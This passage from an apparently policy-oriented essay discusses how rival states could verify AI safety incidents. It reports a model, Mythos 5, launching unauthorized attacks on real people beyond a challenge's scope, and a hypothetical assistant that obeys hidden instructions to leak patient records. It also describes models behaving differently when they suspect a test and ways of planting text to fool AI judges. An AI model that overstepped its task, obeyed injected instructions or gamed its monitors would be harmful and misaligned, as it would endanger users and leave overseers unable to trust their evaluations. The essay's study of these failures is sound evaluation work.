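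The model's answers to direct questions didn't match this behavior. Once the summary contained about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. This matters in any dispute where a host state offers an interview with the model as evidence. Heron might consistently answer that it would never follow a hidden instruction to send out patient records, and then follow one in the middle of a task.

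Anthropic used replays to measure separately how often Mythos 5 started the attack and how often it stopped once the attack was under way. The model started the attack in 83% of replays, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). When the researchers inserted remarks about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it unprompted in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it had further information that the developers were real and the approach was wrong.

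Warnings about harm made a great difference in one of Anthropic's experiments and almost none in the institute's, probably because of timing. The institute restarted the model when the model was about to submit the code and had already chosen its plan. The fair comparison is therefore with Anthropic's figures for an attack under way, where warnings had a similarly small effect. If the two organizations had belonged to rival states and each had published only a headline number, the states could have argued over the difference for months.

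The replay figures are also easy to misquote. "Mythos 5 attacked in 25 of 25 tests" is true of the replays, but it leaves out that every replay began at a point the model had reached in one run out of 43. A replay estimates what the model does after reaching that point, not how often it gets there.

### Whether it was an isolated case

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for the behavior elsewhere by building 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and counting how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. This was closer to a replication than a reproduction, since the scenarios were new.

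| Model | Runs | Share that attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be luck. Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory before finishing in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the task, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Because the 300 runs share 100 scenarios, they are not independent, and even a score of zero does not rule out rare failures.

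### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both organizations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer Anthropic models did much better. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Both organizations also accepted that the incident was serious. Anthropic did not dispute that its model had taken the actions or that they had affected real people.

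Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training may have helped the newer models do better, XenoSpectrum reported. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently credit alignment, because the newer models were also much better at recognizing that someone was testing their conduct. This caution seems right to me on the published evidence. Better training may well explain part of the drop, but neither set of replays can show how much.

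The accounts also differ, to a lesser degree, on safeguards. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic said that the protections in its commercial systems would have flagged the behavior. The institute's report cites Anthropic's conclusion that, in a different incident, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The two statements concern different incidents and possibly different safeguards, so both may be true. A buyer would still want to know which protections cover which uses.

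The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked independently. They shared findings during the work, and a few researchers on each side had access to the unredacted transcripts. The institute also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run the simulations and classify the results, including those for Opus 5 itself. That may be harmless when a British laboratory and an American company are cooperating. But if an American model classified a Chinese model's transcripts, Beijing would object and could reasonably ask for people or a second model to check a sample. METR is due to review the incident independently.

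### Models that suspect a test

A test can overstate or understate a model's danger if the model detects signs of testing. If it identifies the hospital network as fake, it may do things it would avoid in a real hospital, because nobody can get hurt. The test then overstates the danger, and a host state can use this possibility to dismiss a bad result. If the model identifies the test as a check on whether it behaves well, it may behave better than usual. An accusing state can therefore dismiss a good result by arguing that the test understated the danger.

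Models showed both kinds of suspicion in the institute's 100 challenges. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified the exercise as one 45% of the time when asked afterwards what it was for. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often while they were working.

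A host state's argument that its model "knew it wasn't real" should carry little weight, because a model that attacks whenever it believes a target is fake is dangerous if it is often wrong. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated when he was real, and its reasons were poor. For example, it treated his use of AI coding tools as evidence that he was part of the exercise. Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model said the test was a simulation.

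The opposite problem may be growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small forum study from November, measured how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and used one very artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if the effect is real, a host-state laboratory could add a similar line to its rerun, perhaps as a routine notice to staff, and truthfully report that it had failed to reproduce most of the behavior.

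The rerun should therefore use the original wording exactly, and the laboratory should record each result along with any suspicion of a test in the model's output. Suppose a rerun of the filter test yields one success in 300, which counts as "not reproduced" under the proposed rule. Suppose also that Heron's output mentioned a possible test in 250 of the runs, and that the success came from the other 50. One success in 50 gives an interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%, which contains the 2% floor, so the result should be recorded as undecided. Dropping the 250 runs is an imperfect correction, because the letters that prompted those mentions may differ in other ways from the rest. The laboratory could then try again with more realistic material, such as ordinary appointment requests from a hospital with the patients' details replaced.

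Models can also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Even a measurement like Anthropic's needs access to the model's internal workings, which the developer of a hosted model such as Heron has but the accusing state doesn't.

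## Agreeing on what counts as dangerous and how severe it is

After a second laboratory has rerun the attack on Heron, it is better to settle whether the transcripts show the behavior before judging how severe it is. Governments tend to do both at once, as when a ministry calls a result "a grave failure" or "a harmless quirk". Honest graders from either country should agree on whether Heron sent the records, but they may never agree on how much it matters, because that depends partly on what each country fears.

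Heron is an easy case on the first question because the mail server's log shows whether a record arrived. Many red-team findings consist only of text. If a tester asks a model how to make a poison and gets four paragraphs back, someone has to read them and decide whether the model complied, partly complied or produced confident nonsense. When there are thousands of answers, testers usually have another AI model do this.

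### How reliable automated judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), published in March by researchers in Munich and Montreal, compared four automated judges with human readers. The team drew 100 harmful requests from a standard set of 400 and put them to four open-weight models using five methods, which ranged from asking directly to using a computer to search for strings of characters that unlock an answer. A separate AI judge screened the results, and people labelled the answers it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired others to label 4,272 more.

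For the main comparison, the team selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would score about 50%. When testers had simply asked a small Llama model for harmful content, one widely used judge classified the answers correctly as little as 45% of the time. It reached 58% on answers from a larger Gemma model. On average, the four judges did only slightly better than guessing.

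These errors can change which attack looks most effective. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request and keeps the answer the judge rates most harmful, so it also tends to pick out answers the judge wrongly rated as harmful. The team corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. After this correction, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest on the smallest model.

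The screening judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer behind the 45% figure, so the test left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy over all of a model's answers would be much higher, but a success rate is a count of flagged answers, so wrong flags inflate it. The study can't show how many harmful answers judges miss, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages are probably swapped, in which case nearly four in five of the screening judge's flags were false alarms.

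For two rival states, the worst feature of such a judge is that its accuracy depends on whose model it is grading. Suppose two models each comply with 10 of 100 forbidden requests. The judge catches all ten in both cases, but it also wrongly flags 2 of the first model's refusals and 20 of the second's, perhaps because the second model repeats the dangerous words while it refuses. The reported rates are 12% and 30%, although the true rate is 10% for both. This could happen without anyone cheating if the accusing state had tuned its judge on its own country's models. A third party should therefore ask for the judge's error rate on each model separately, based on human labels for both flagged and unflagged answers.

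A developer could also fool an AI judge deliberately. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 ways of planting text in an answer to raise its score from an AI judge. The judges were vulnerable, and none of the eight defenses tested was best on every measure. A commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud resisted the standard attacks but was fooled by specially optimized text with a long suffix. The tests used translations, computer code and exam solutions rather than harmful content, but a model trained to add a few phrases that judges tend to score as refusal might well fool them in the same way. A signed log would not expose this, because the misleading phrases really are part of the model's answer.

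### Blind grading by a mixed panel

In a dispute between governments, people should grade at least the answers that determine the result. A panel could have six graders, with two from the accusing state, two from the host state and two from countries on neither side. Someone outside the panel would first remove the names of the model and the laboratory from every transcript, and mix in answers from other models, including the accusing state's own. Each grader would then work alone, using the same written rule, and submit all their grades before seeing anyone else's.

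Graders may still guess where an answer came from, since models have recognizable styles and their answers sometimes include the developer's name. The organizers can ask graders afterwards which country's model they thought wrote each answer, and check whether they were harsher on answers they attributed to the rival's model. Language is harder to deal with, because a grader who can't read Chinese has to grade Chinese answers in translation, and the grade then depends partly on the translator's choices.

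Suppose one grader from each side reads the same 100 answers:

| | Host-state grader: harmful | Host-state grader: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing-state grader: harmful | 15 | 15 |
| Accusing-state grader: harmless | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But both call most answers harmless, so they would often agree by luck. The accusing-state grader says "harmful" 30% of the time and the host-state grader 20%. If they graded at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 62% of answers. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* measures how far they got from there toward full agreement:

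κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. A common rule of thumb calls 0.47 "moderate".

The 20 disagreements are probably more useful than the kappa. The accusing state's grader was harsher in 15 of them. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time, so the two graders are probably reading the rule differently. They can discuss a few examples, tighten the wording and grade a new set.

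The table also limits how much the quarrel can matter. Counting only the answers that both graders called harmful, the success rate is 15%. Counting those that either called harmful, it is 35%. If the two governments had agreed that anything above 5% was worth acting on, they could stop arguing about the other 20 answers. (They would still have to allow for chance, as in any rerun.)

Agreement doesn't prove that graders are right. On several requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the automated judges were almost unanimous and still contradicted the human labels. People who have learned the same rule can also make the same mistakes because of it. The study's labellers scored whether a model had tried to comply, so they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions would never work. This is a reasonable way to test whether a safeguard worked but a poor measure of danger.

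### Five parts of severity

On the study's scale, 1 was an outright refusal and 5 was full compliance. A model that happily wrote an insulting limerick about a classmate would get a 5, and one that gave half a working recipe for a nerve agent, with warnings, would get a 3. A severity scale has to rank consequences instead, and it is easier to argue about in parts:

- *Harm made possible* is the worst realistic outcome if somebody exploits the behavior.
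- *Help beyond public sources* is how much further a person gets with the model than with a library and a search engine. Testers can estimate it by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model.
- *Skill and effort* covers what the attacker needs to know, pay for and have access to.
- *Share of users exposed* is the proportion of real installations in which the behavior could occur.
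- *Reversibility* covers both the damage and the fault, since a developer can patch a hosted model but can't recall a downloaded one.

A model can look more dangerous on one of these parts than on another. The British and American institutes that reported Kimi K3's weak safeguards in July 2026 also measured how much damage it could do. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The test scores each attack by how far it gets, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 never reached that final stage, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times and finished it once. It reached step 17 on average, compared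 with step 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models on harm and help. But Moonshot AI planned to release its weights within days, so the model did badly on reversibility. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. A ministry that called Kimi K3 less dangerous than its American rivals would be right about some of the five parts and quite possibly wrong about others.

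The governments in the Heron case could each rate all five parts and publish the ratings side by side. The entries in this example are invented.

| Part | Accusing state | Host state | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm made possible | High: theft of patient records | High | Nothing to settle |
| Help beyond public sources | High: the attacker never has to break in | Low: a fake email to staff works as well | A trial of both methods on the copied network |
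| Skill and effort | Low: one line of text | Moderate: the laboratory tried 12 lines to find a good one | Asking people who have never seen the attack to write their own |
| Share of users exposed | Most hospitals | Few hospitals | The developer's count of customers with the email filter off |
| Reversibility | Poor: leaked records stay leaked | Fair: a patch reaches every customer | Nothing, since both are true |

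The health minister learns more from this than from hearing that one side says "critical" and the other "minor". Resolving two of the disagreements requires an experiment, and resolving one requires a number the developer already has.

### What happened to two older scales

Software security has used a common severity scale, the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), for about two decades. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on the answers to a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly the flaw compromises confidential data.

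Applying it to Heron shows where the trouble starts. Assume that the attack comes over a network, needs no account, exposes all the confidential data and damages nothing else. Two questions remain. A clerk has to ask Heron to update the appointments before it reads the letter, which may or may not count as "user interaction". And the attack fails 38% of the time, which may or may not make its "complexity" high. Under version 3.1 of the scale, the formula gives these scores:

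| Does the clerk's request count as user interaction? | Does the failure rate make complexity high? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.5 (high) |
| Yes | No | 6.5 (medium) |
| No | Yes | 5.9 (medium) |
| Yes | Yes | 5.3 (medium) |

Both governments could accept every fact about the attack and still publish different severity labels, each with a correct calculation behind it.

Ordinary security staff disagree in this way even with no national interest at stake. Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 users of the scale and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. An earlier paper from Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring and colleagues, 2018), cited a test in which more than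 half the participants could not consistently stay within a range of four points, which is wider than the scale's "high" and "critical" bands combined. Most of Wunder's participants knew about these problems and still found the scale useful. That seems fair for deciding what to patch first, but the scale is much less suited to deciding whether a country should ban a rival's product.

Nuclear regulators use a coarser scale. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels above zero, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below, so small differences of judgment matter less. The country where the event happened assigns the level.

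On March 12, 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami, Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant at level 4. It raised the rating to level 5 on March 18 and to level 7, the maximum, on April 12. The French regulator had already put the accident at level 6 in mid-March. Most of the radioactive material that justified level 7 had escaped weeks before the April announcement. Japan's regulator raised the rating in April because it now had estimates of the total release and counted the damaged reactors together, but many people abroad thought the plant was getting worse.

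A host state that rates its own accident has a reason to rate it low at first, although the chaos of those first days may explain the Japanese figures just as well. For AI findings, governments could borrow the wide steps and the provisional ratings, but they should let other parties publish a rating alongside the host state's. Each rating should include its date and the evidence behind it. Then if Heron's rating goes up after the developer reveals how many hospitals run without the filter, readers can see that the increase came from new information rather than a change in the model.

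### Where American and Chinese thresholds overlap

Neither government has published thresholds for the incident channel, but many organizations have published documents describing what they consider too dangerous. AI companies began to publish such documents in late 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, none of them from mainland China.

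| Document | Status | How it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Company policy | Abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy | The smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm |
| California's SB 53 | State law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
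| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Official guidance | Five risk levels, based on a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | Voluntary | Yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk |

SB 53 doesn't ban models that cross its line. It makes large developers publish how they assess and manage such risks.

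All these documents cover chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* includes chemical and biological risks among its three kinds of catastrophe. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the Chinese government's framework warns that extremists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies the laboratory's own framework to current models, includes biological and chemical risks among its seven areas.

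Both sides also list cyberattacks and loss of human control. SB 53 counts cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Descriptions of loss of control vary. SB 53 refers to a model evading its developer's or user's control, Google DeepMind to misalignment, and the Shanghai laboratory to self-replication, scheming and uncontrolled AI research. The Chinese government's framework puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers names the same three dangers and adds harmful manipulation, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). A third party could therefore start from these three without appearing to take a side.

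The two sides agree less than the headings suggest. The Chinese government's framework includes keeping sensitive weapons material out of the training data as a countermeasure, so a model that can recite dangerous chemistry from a university textbook has in some sense failed, whether or not the recital helps anyone. California's SB 53 excludes information that people could get in much the same form from public sources. An official in Beijing could therefore find a fault in the same transcript that an official in California would pass. The two sides would have to choose one of these tests before they could grade a weapons finding together. Measuring the help a model gives beyond public sources seems the better choice because it shows how much the model adds to the danger.

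Few of the documents give numbers that a laboratory could test against. One exception is xAI's framework of August 2025, under which a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biological and chemical weapons. The Shanghai laboratory goes further than most by publishing its results. It reported that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line, but that most were past the yellow line for persuasion, and it couldn't rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. Chinese researchers have also borrowed an American method for grading severity. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts language-model risks into high, medium and low with an adapted version of DREAD. Microsoft developed that scheme to rate damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and ease of discovery, which are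 similar to the five parts above.

Chinese companies themselves have published much less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares developers' thresholds and lists no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately. But if a host state says its model is below a shared threshold, there will often be no earlier published result to compare with the accusing state's.

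### Political content

On some subjects, rival governments will judge the same model behavior in opposite ways. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it reported their repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives as a shortcoming, alongside their jailbreak and hijacking rates. According to NIST, the models repeated four times as many of these "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models did.

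The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong reported that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI later scored Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded the questions by then, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with DeepSeek's.

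Chinese rules take the opposite approach to part of this subject. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 kinds of risk in training data and generated content. The list starts with incitement to subvert state power, followed by harm to national security, national interests or the national image. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

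*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that researchers asked two models about detention camps for Uyghurs. One of DeepSeek's models replied that there was no evidence the camps existed. A model built from it replied that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CAISI would presumably score the first answer as a fault, and a Chinese examiner would probably fail the second for harming the national image. A larger or more carefully blinded panel couldn't reconcile these grades, because both graders would have read the answers correctly but applied different rules about what a good answer is.

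A company could in principle avoid some of the conflict by releasing a different version abroad, since the Chinese measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. But developers often publish one set of weights for everyone. It is unclear whether foreign users can remove the politics from these models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove it, while Albergotti reported that derived models don't always keep it. The result may depend on how much developers retrain the model.

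The United States also has political rules for AI. An order President Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. A Chinese laboratory could use its own questions to score American models on whether they repeat official American positions, and publish the result as a safety finding.

If the accusing state puts scores for political narratives in the same report as hijacking rates, the host state can easily dismiss the whole report as political, including the parts that a neutral laboratory could confirm in an afternoon. Neither CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute included a score for political narratives. CAISI didn't present the omission as a change of policy, but separate reports would be sensible whatever the reason.

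### A short list of shared dangers

The two governments could avoid the conflict by jointly rating severity only for dangers that both already recognize: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the head of Beijing-based Concordia AI called for international consensus on red lines of roughly this kind. A government that has already written these dangers into its own documents can't easily call them a foreign invention. Each danger could also hurt the country that made the model, which gives that country's government some reason to want an accurate answer. Because there are only three dangers, experts could write a detailed grading rule for each, with worked examples, before any dispute starts.

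But the short list leaves out some harms that matter, including the one in the Heron finding. A hospital that loses its patients' records has suffered badly, but nobody has built a weapon, the losses are far below a billion dollars, and Heron was following instructions, although they came from the wrong person. The list also leaves out fraud, discrimination and harm to children. A government with a finding that the list doesn't cover would be tempted to exaggerate it, for example by describing a hijacked booking assistant as a loss of human control.

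Some of these could join the list without any clash of values. The Chinese standard counts violations of privacy and personal-information rights among its 31 risks, so an official in Beijing would have trouble arguing that leaking patient records is acceptable. However, the standard doesn't help rank risks by severity. An answer that promotes terrorism counts against the 90% the same as one that discriminates by age, so a developer can meet the figure without anyone asking which failures were the worst.

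Washington and Beijing will leave political content off any joint list, which is a serious loss for some third parties. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that a Kimi model switched to party messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four, even when the question was about another country. Across the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with significant party framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. A country whose schools or newspapers use these models has good reason to care about this.

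For everything outside the list, the two governments can still agree on what a model does and leave the question of how dangerous that is to whoever has to decide. A mixed panel could confirm that a model gives a particular answer to a particular question in about a quarter of attempts, without ruling on whether the answer is a fault. It could also confirm that Heron sends out patient records in about 62% of runs with the filter off. The health minister's own privacy law already establishes how serious that is, so she doesn't need a ruling from Beijing or Washington.

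## Having a neutral laboratory repeat the test

Someone still has to rerun the attack on Heron, and the health minister has little reason to trust a laboratory that belongs to either government. She would have trouble finding a neutral one, because most laboratories that can test a leading AI model depend for money or access on a government or an AI company, usually in a country that has taken a side.

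Chemical weapons inspectors have the same problem, and they manage without neutral laboratories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 treaty banning these weapons, sends the samples its inspectors collect to *designated laboratories* run by member states. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 countries. China, Russia and the United States have two each, Iran has one, and several belong to armed forces. The OPCW can rely on them because it tests them often, plants samples whose contents it already knows, and doesn't depend on a single laboratory's result. An AI version would need a neutral organizer but could use partisan laboratories.

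### How the OPCW examines its laboratories

To win designation, a laboratory must pass *proficiency tests*, in which it looks for chemicals that the organizers have added to a sample, sometimes at only a few parts per million. OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) sets a limit of 15 days. The laboratory must identify each chemical by at least two techniques and submit all supporting data. It gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses one for each it misses, but it fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that isn't there. That seems right, since a false alarm in a real case could lead to a false accusation of using a banned weapon.

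The OPCW's designated laboratories normally take a test every year, and they need three A's, or two A's and a B, on their last three tests. Those that fall short can be suspended or lose their status, and the OPCW stops sending them real samples.

In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers, according to the OPCW (2026). Of the 25 regular participants, 12 identified all seven chemicals with good enough data. Those 12 included two laboratories each from China and Russia, and one each from Iran, the United States and Britain. A Hungarian laboratory also reported all seven but got a D because its data supported none of them.

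Four of the 29 designated laboratories are suspended. They are presumably the ones in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only four with a recent grade below B. Three of those countries are American allies, which makes it hard for Moscow or Beijing to dismiss the tests as a Western tool.

In a real investigation, the OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories are working on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. A presentation from AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency, shows a designated laboratory receiving the sample along with a blank, which is similar material without the suspect chemical, and a control, which contains something the organizers added. These can serve as *blind controls*, test items whose contents the organizers know and the laboratory doesn't. A laboratory that finds a nerve agent in the blank has made a mistake, and one that finds nothing in the control could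 also have missed the suspect chemical in the sample.

### What the laboratories settled after Salisbury

On March 4, 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the chemical as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, and blamed Russia. Britain then asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check the identification, but not to say who was responsible.

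OPCW experts collected blood from the three victims and samples from the places where the Skripals had reportedly come into contact with the poison. Back at their own laboratory, they split each sample in front of a British expert and gave Britain one part, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). The environmental samples went to two designated laboratories and the blood went to another two.

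On April 12 the OPCW announced that the laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification and that the chemical was very pure. The OPCW's public *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) did not name the chemical, but a classified version available to member states did.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people rather than killing them. RFE/RL reported that he cited a laboratory document dated March 27 and said the agent could be in the arsenals of the United States, Britain and other countries. The head of the OPCW replied in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that an ingredient of BZ had been in a control sample prepared by his own staff. He said the ingredient had nothing to do with Salisbury and that two laboratories had duly reported it.

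The control had worked, but it had also given Russia something to misread or misuse. The OPCW's explanation is convincing, but outsiders had to take its word for it, because it keeps the laboratories' full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identities. It could have avoided this by publishing a hash of the list of controls before it sent out the samples. When Lavrov spoke, it could have published the list itself, so that anyone could check it against the hash and see that the BZ ingredient was on it.

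Russia's formal reply mixed a blanket denial with specific points. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW (Shulgin, 2018) said that British authorities had fabricated the case. He also said, correctly, that the OPCW had not confirmed a Russian origin, since the laboratories had identified the chemical but not its maker. He refused to accept any conclusions until Russian experts could see the victims, the laboratory data and Britain's other information. In a document that the United Nations (2018) circulated, Russia complained that the public summary didn't name the chemical. The request for the laboratory data was Russia's strongest point, because independent chemists could have checked the data.

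For an AI test, the organizer should give the host state the full logs with the laboratories' names removed. If the laboratories all used one standard log format, the logs would probably reveal little about them.

On April 4 Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain to the OPCW's 41-member council, where it needed a two-thirds majority. The proposal lost by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions, according to Security Council Report (2018), an organization that follows UN diplomacy. China, Iran, Azerbaijan, Algeria and Sudan backed it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia fails to muster support for joint inquiry into England spy poisoning* (2018). In June, all the member states voted on the related question of whether the OPCW should be able to say who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and should draw up plans for doing so elsewhere on request. McLeish records 82 votes in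 favor, 24 against and 26 abstentions in *Chemical weapons*.

Neither vote shows whether the laboratories changed anyone's mind. The first took place eight days before the results came out, and the second, in June, was about whether the OPCW should have the power to name a culprit. But Russia, China, India and Iran all voted against that power, and together they run seven of the laboratories on the 2026 list. Governments can therefore take part in a laboratory network while opposing its organization's power to name a culprit.

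The laboratories did narrow the argument. Lavrov himself said that the Swiss laboratory had also found A-234, a Novichok agent, and Russia came to argue mostly about where the poison was from. When the same chemical poisoned two more people nearby that summer, the OPCW (2018) confirmed the match and measured a purity of 97 to 98%. It took until December 2025 for a British public inquiry to conclude that the agent came from Russia, according to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*. Similarly, a laboratory that retests Heron could confirm that Heron sends out patient records, but not whether the developer knew.

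The case also shows that the laboratories need protection. McLeish reports that on April 13, the day after the OPCW announced the results, Dutch intelligence stopped Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to break into the OPCW's computer networks from nearby. The OPCW found no sign that they had obtained anything. The officers had planned to go on to a designated laboratory in Switzerland, according to the UK government's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. A laboratory that held a rival's secret AI model would be an even more tempting target.

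### How a model differs from a chemical sample

Repeating a test is easier in one respect for an AI laboratory than for a chemical one, because copies of a model are exact and a hash can prove that they match. A tenth laboratory could test the same weights years later, whereas a blood sample runs out and two parts of a soil sample may not be identical.

Getting the first copy is harder. In Salisbury, the accusing state controlled the scene and invited the OPCW in. The host state's company has the only copy of Heron, so nobody can collect it without the company's consent. An open-weight model would not have this problem. The company also has much more to lose, because a laboratory that secretly kept Heron's weights would have the company's main product, while one that kept a trace of nerve agent would gain very little.

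A chemist mainly has to say whether a substance is present, but these laboratories would have to measure how often Heron shows the reported behavior. That rate depends on the tools, the letter and the settings, so both laboratories need the copied hospital network as well as the model. A model may also behave differently in a laboratory if it detects signs of a test, a problem that doesn't arise with a nerve agent.

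### A blind test for Heron

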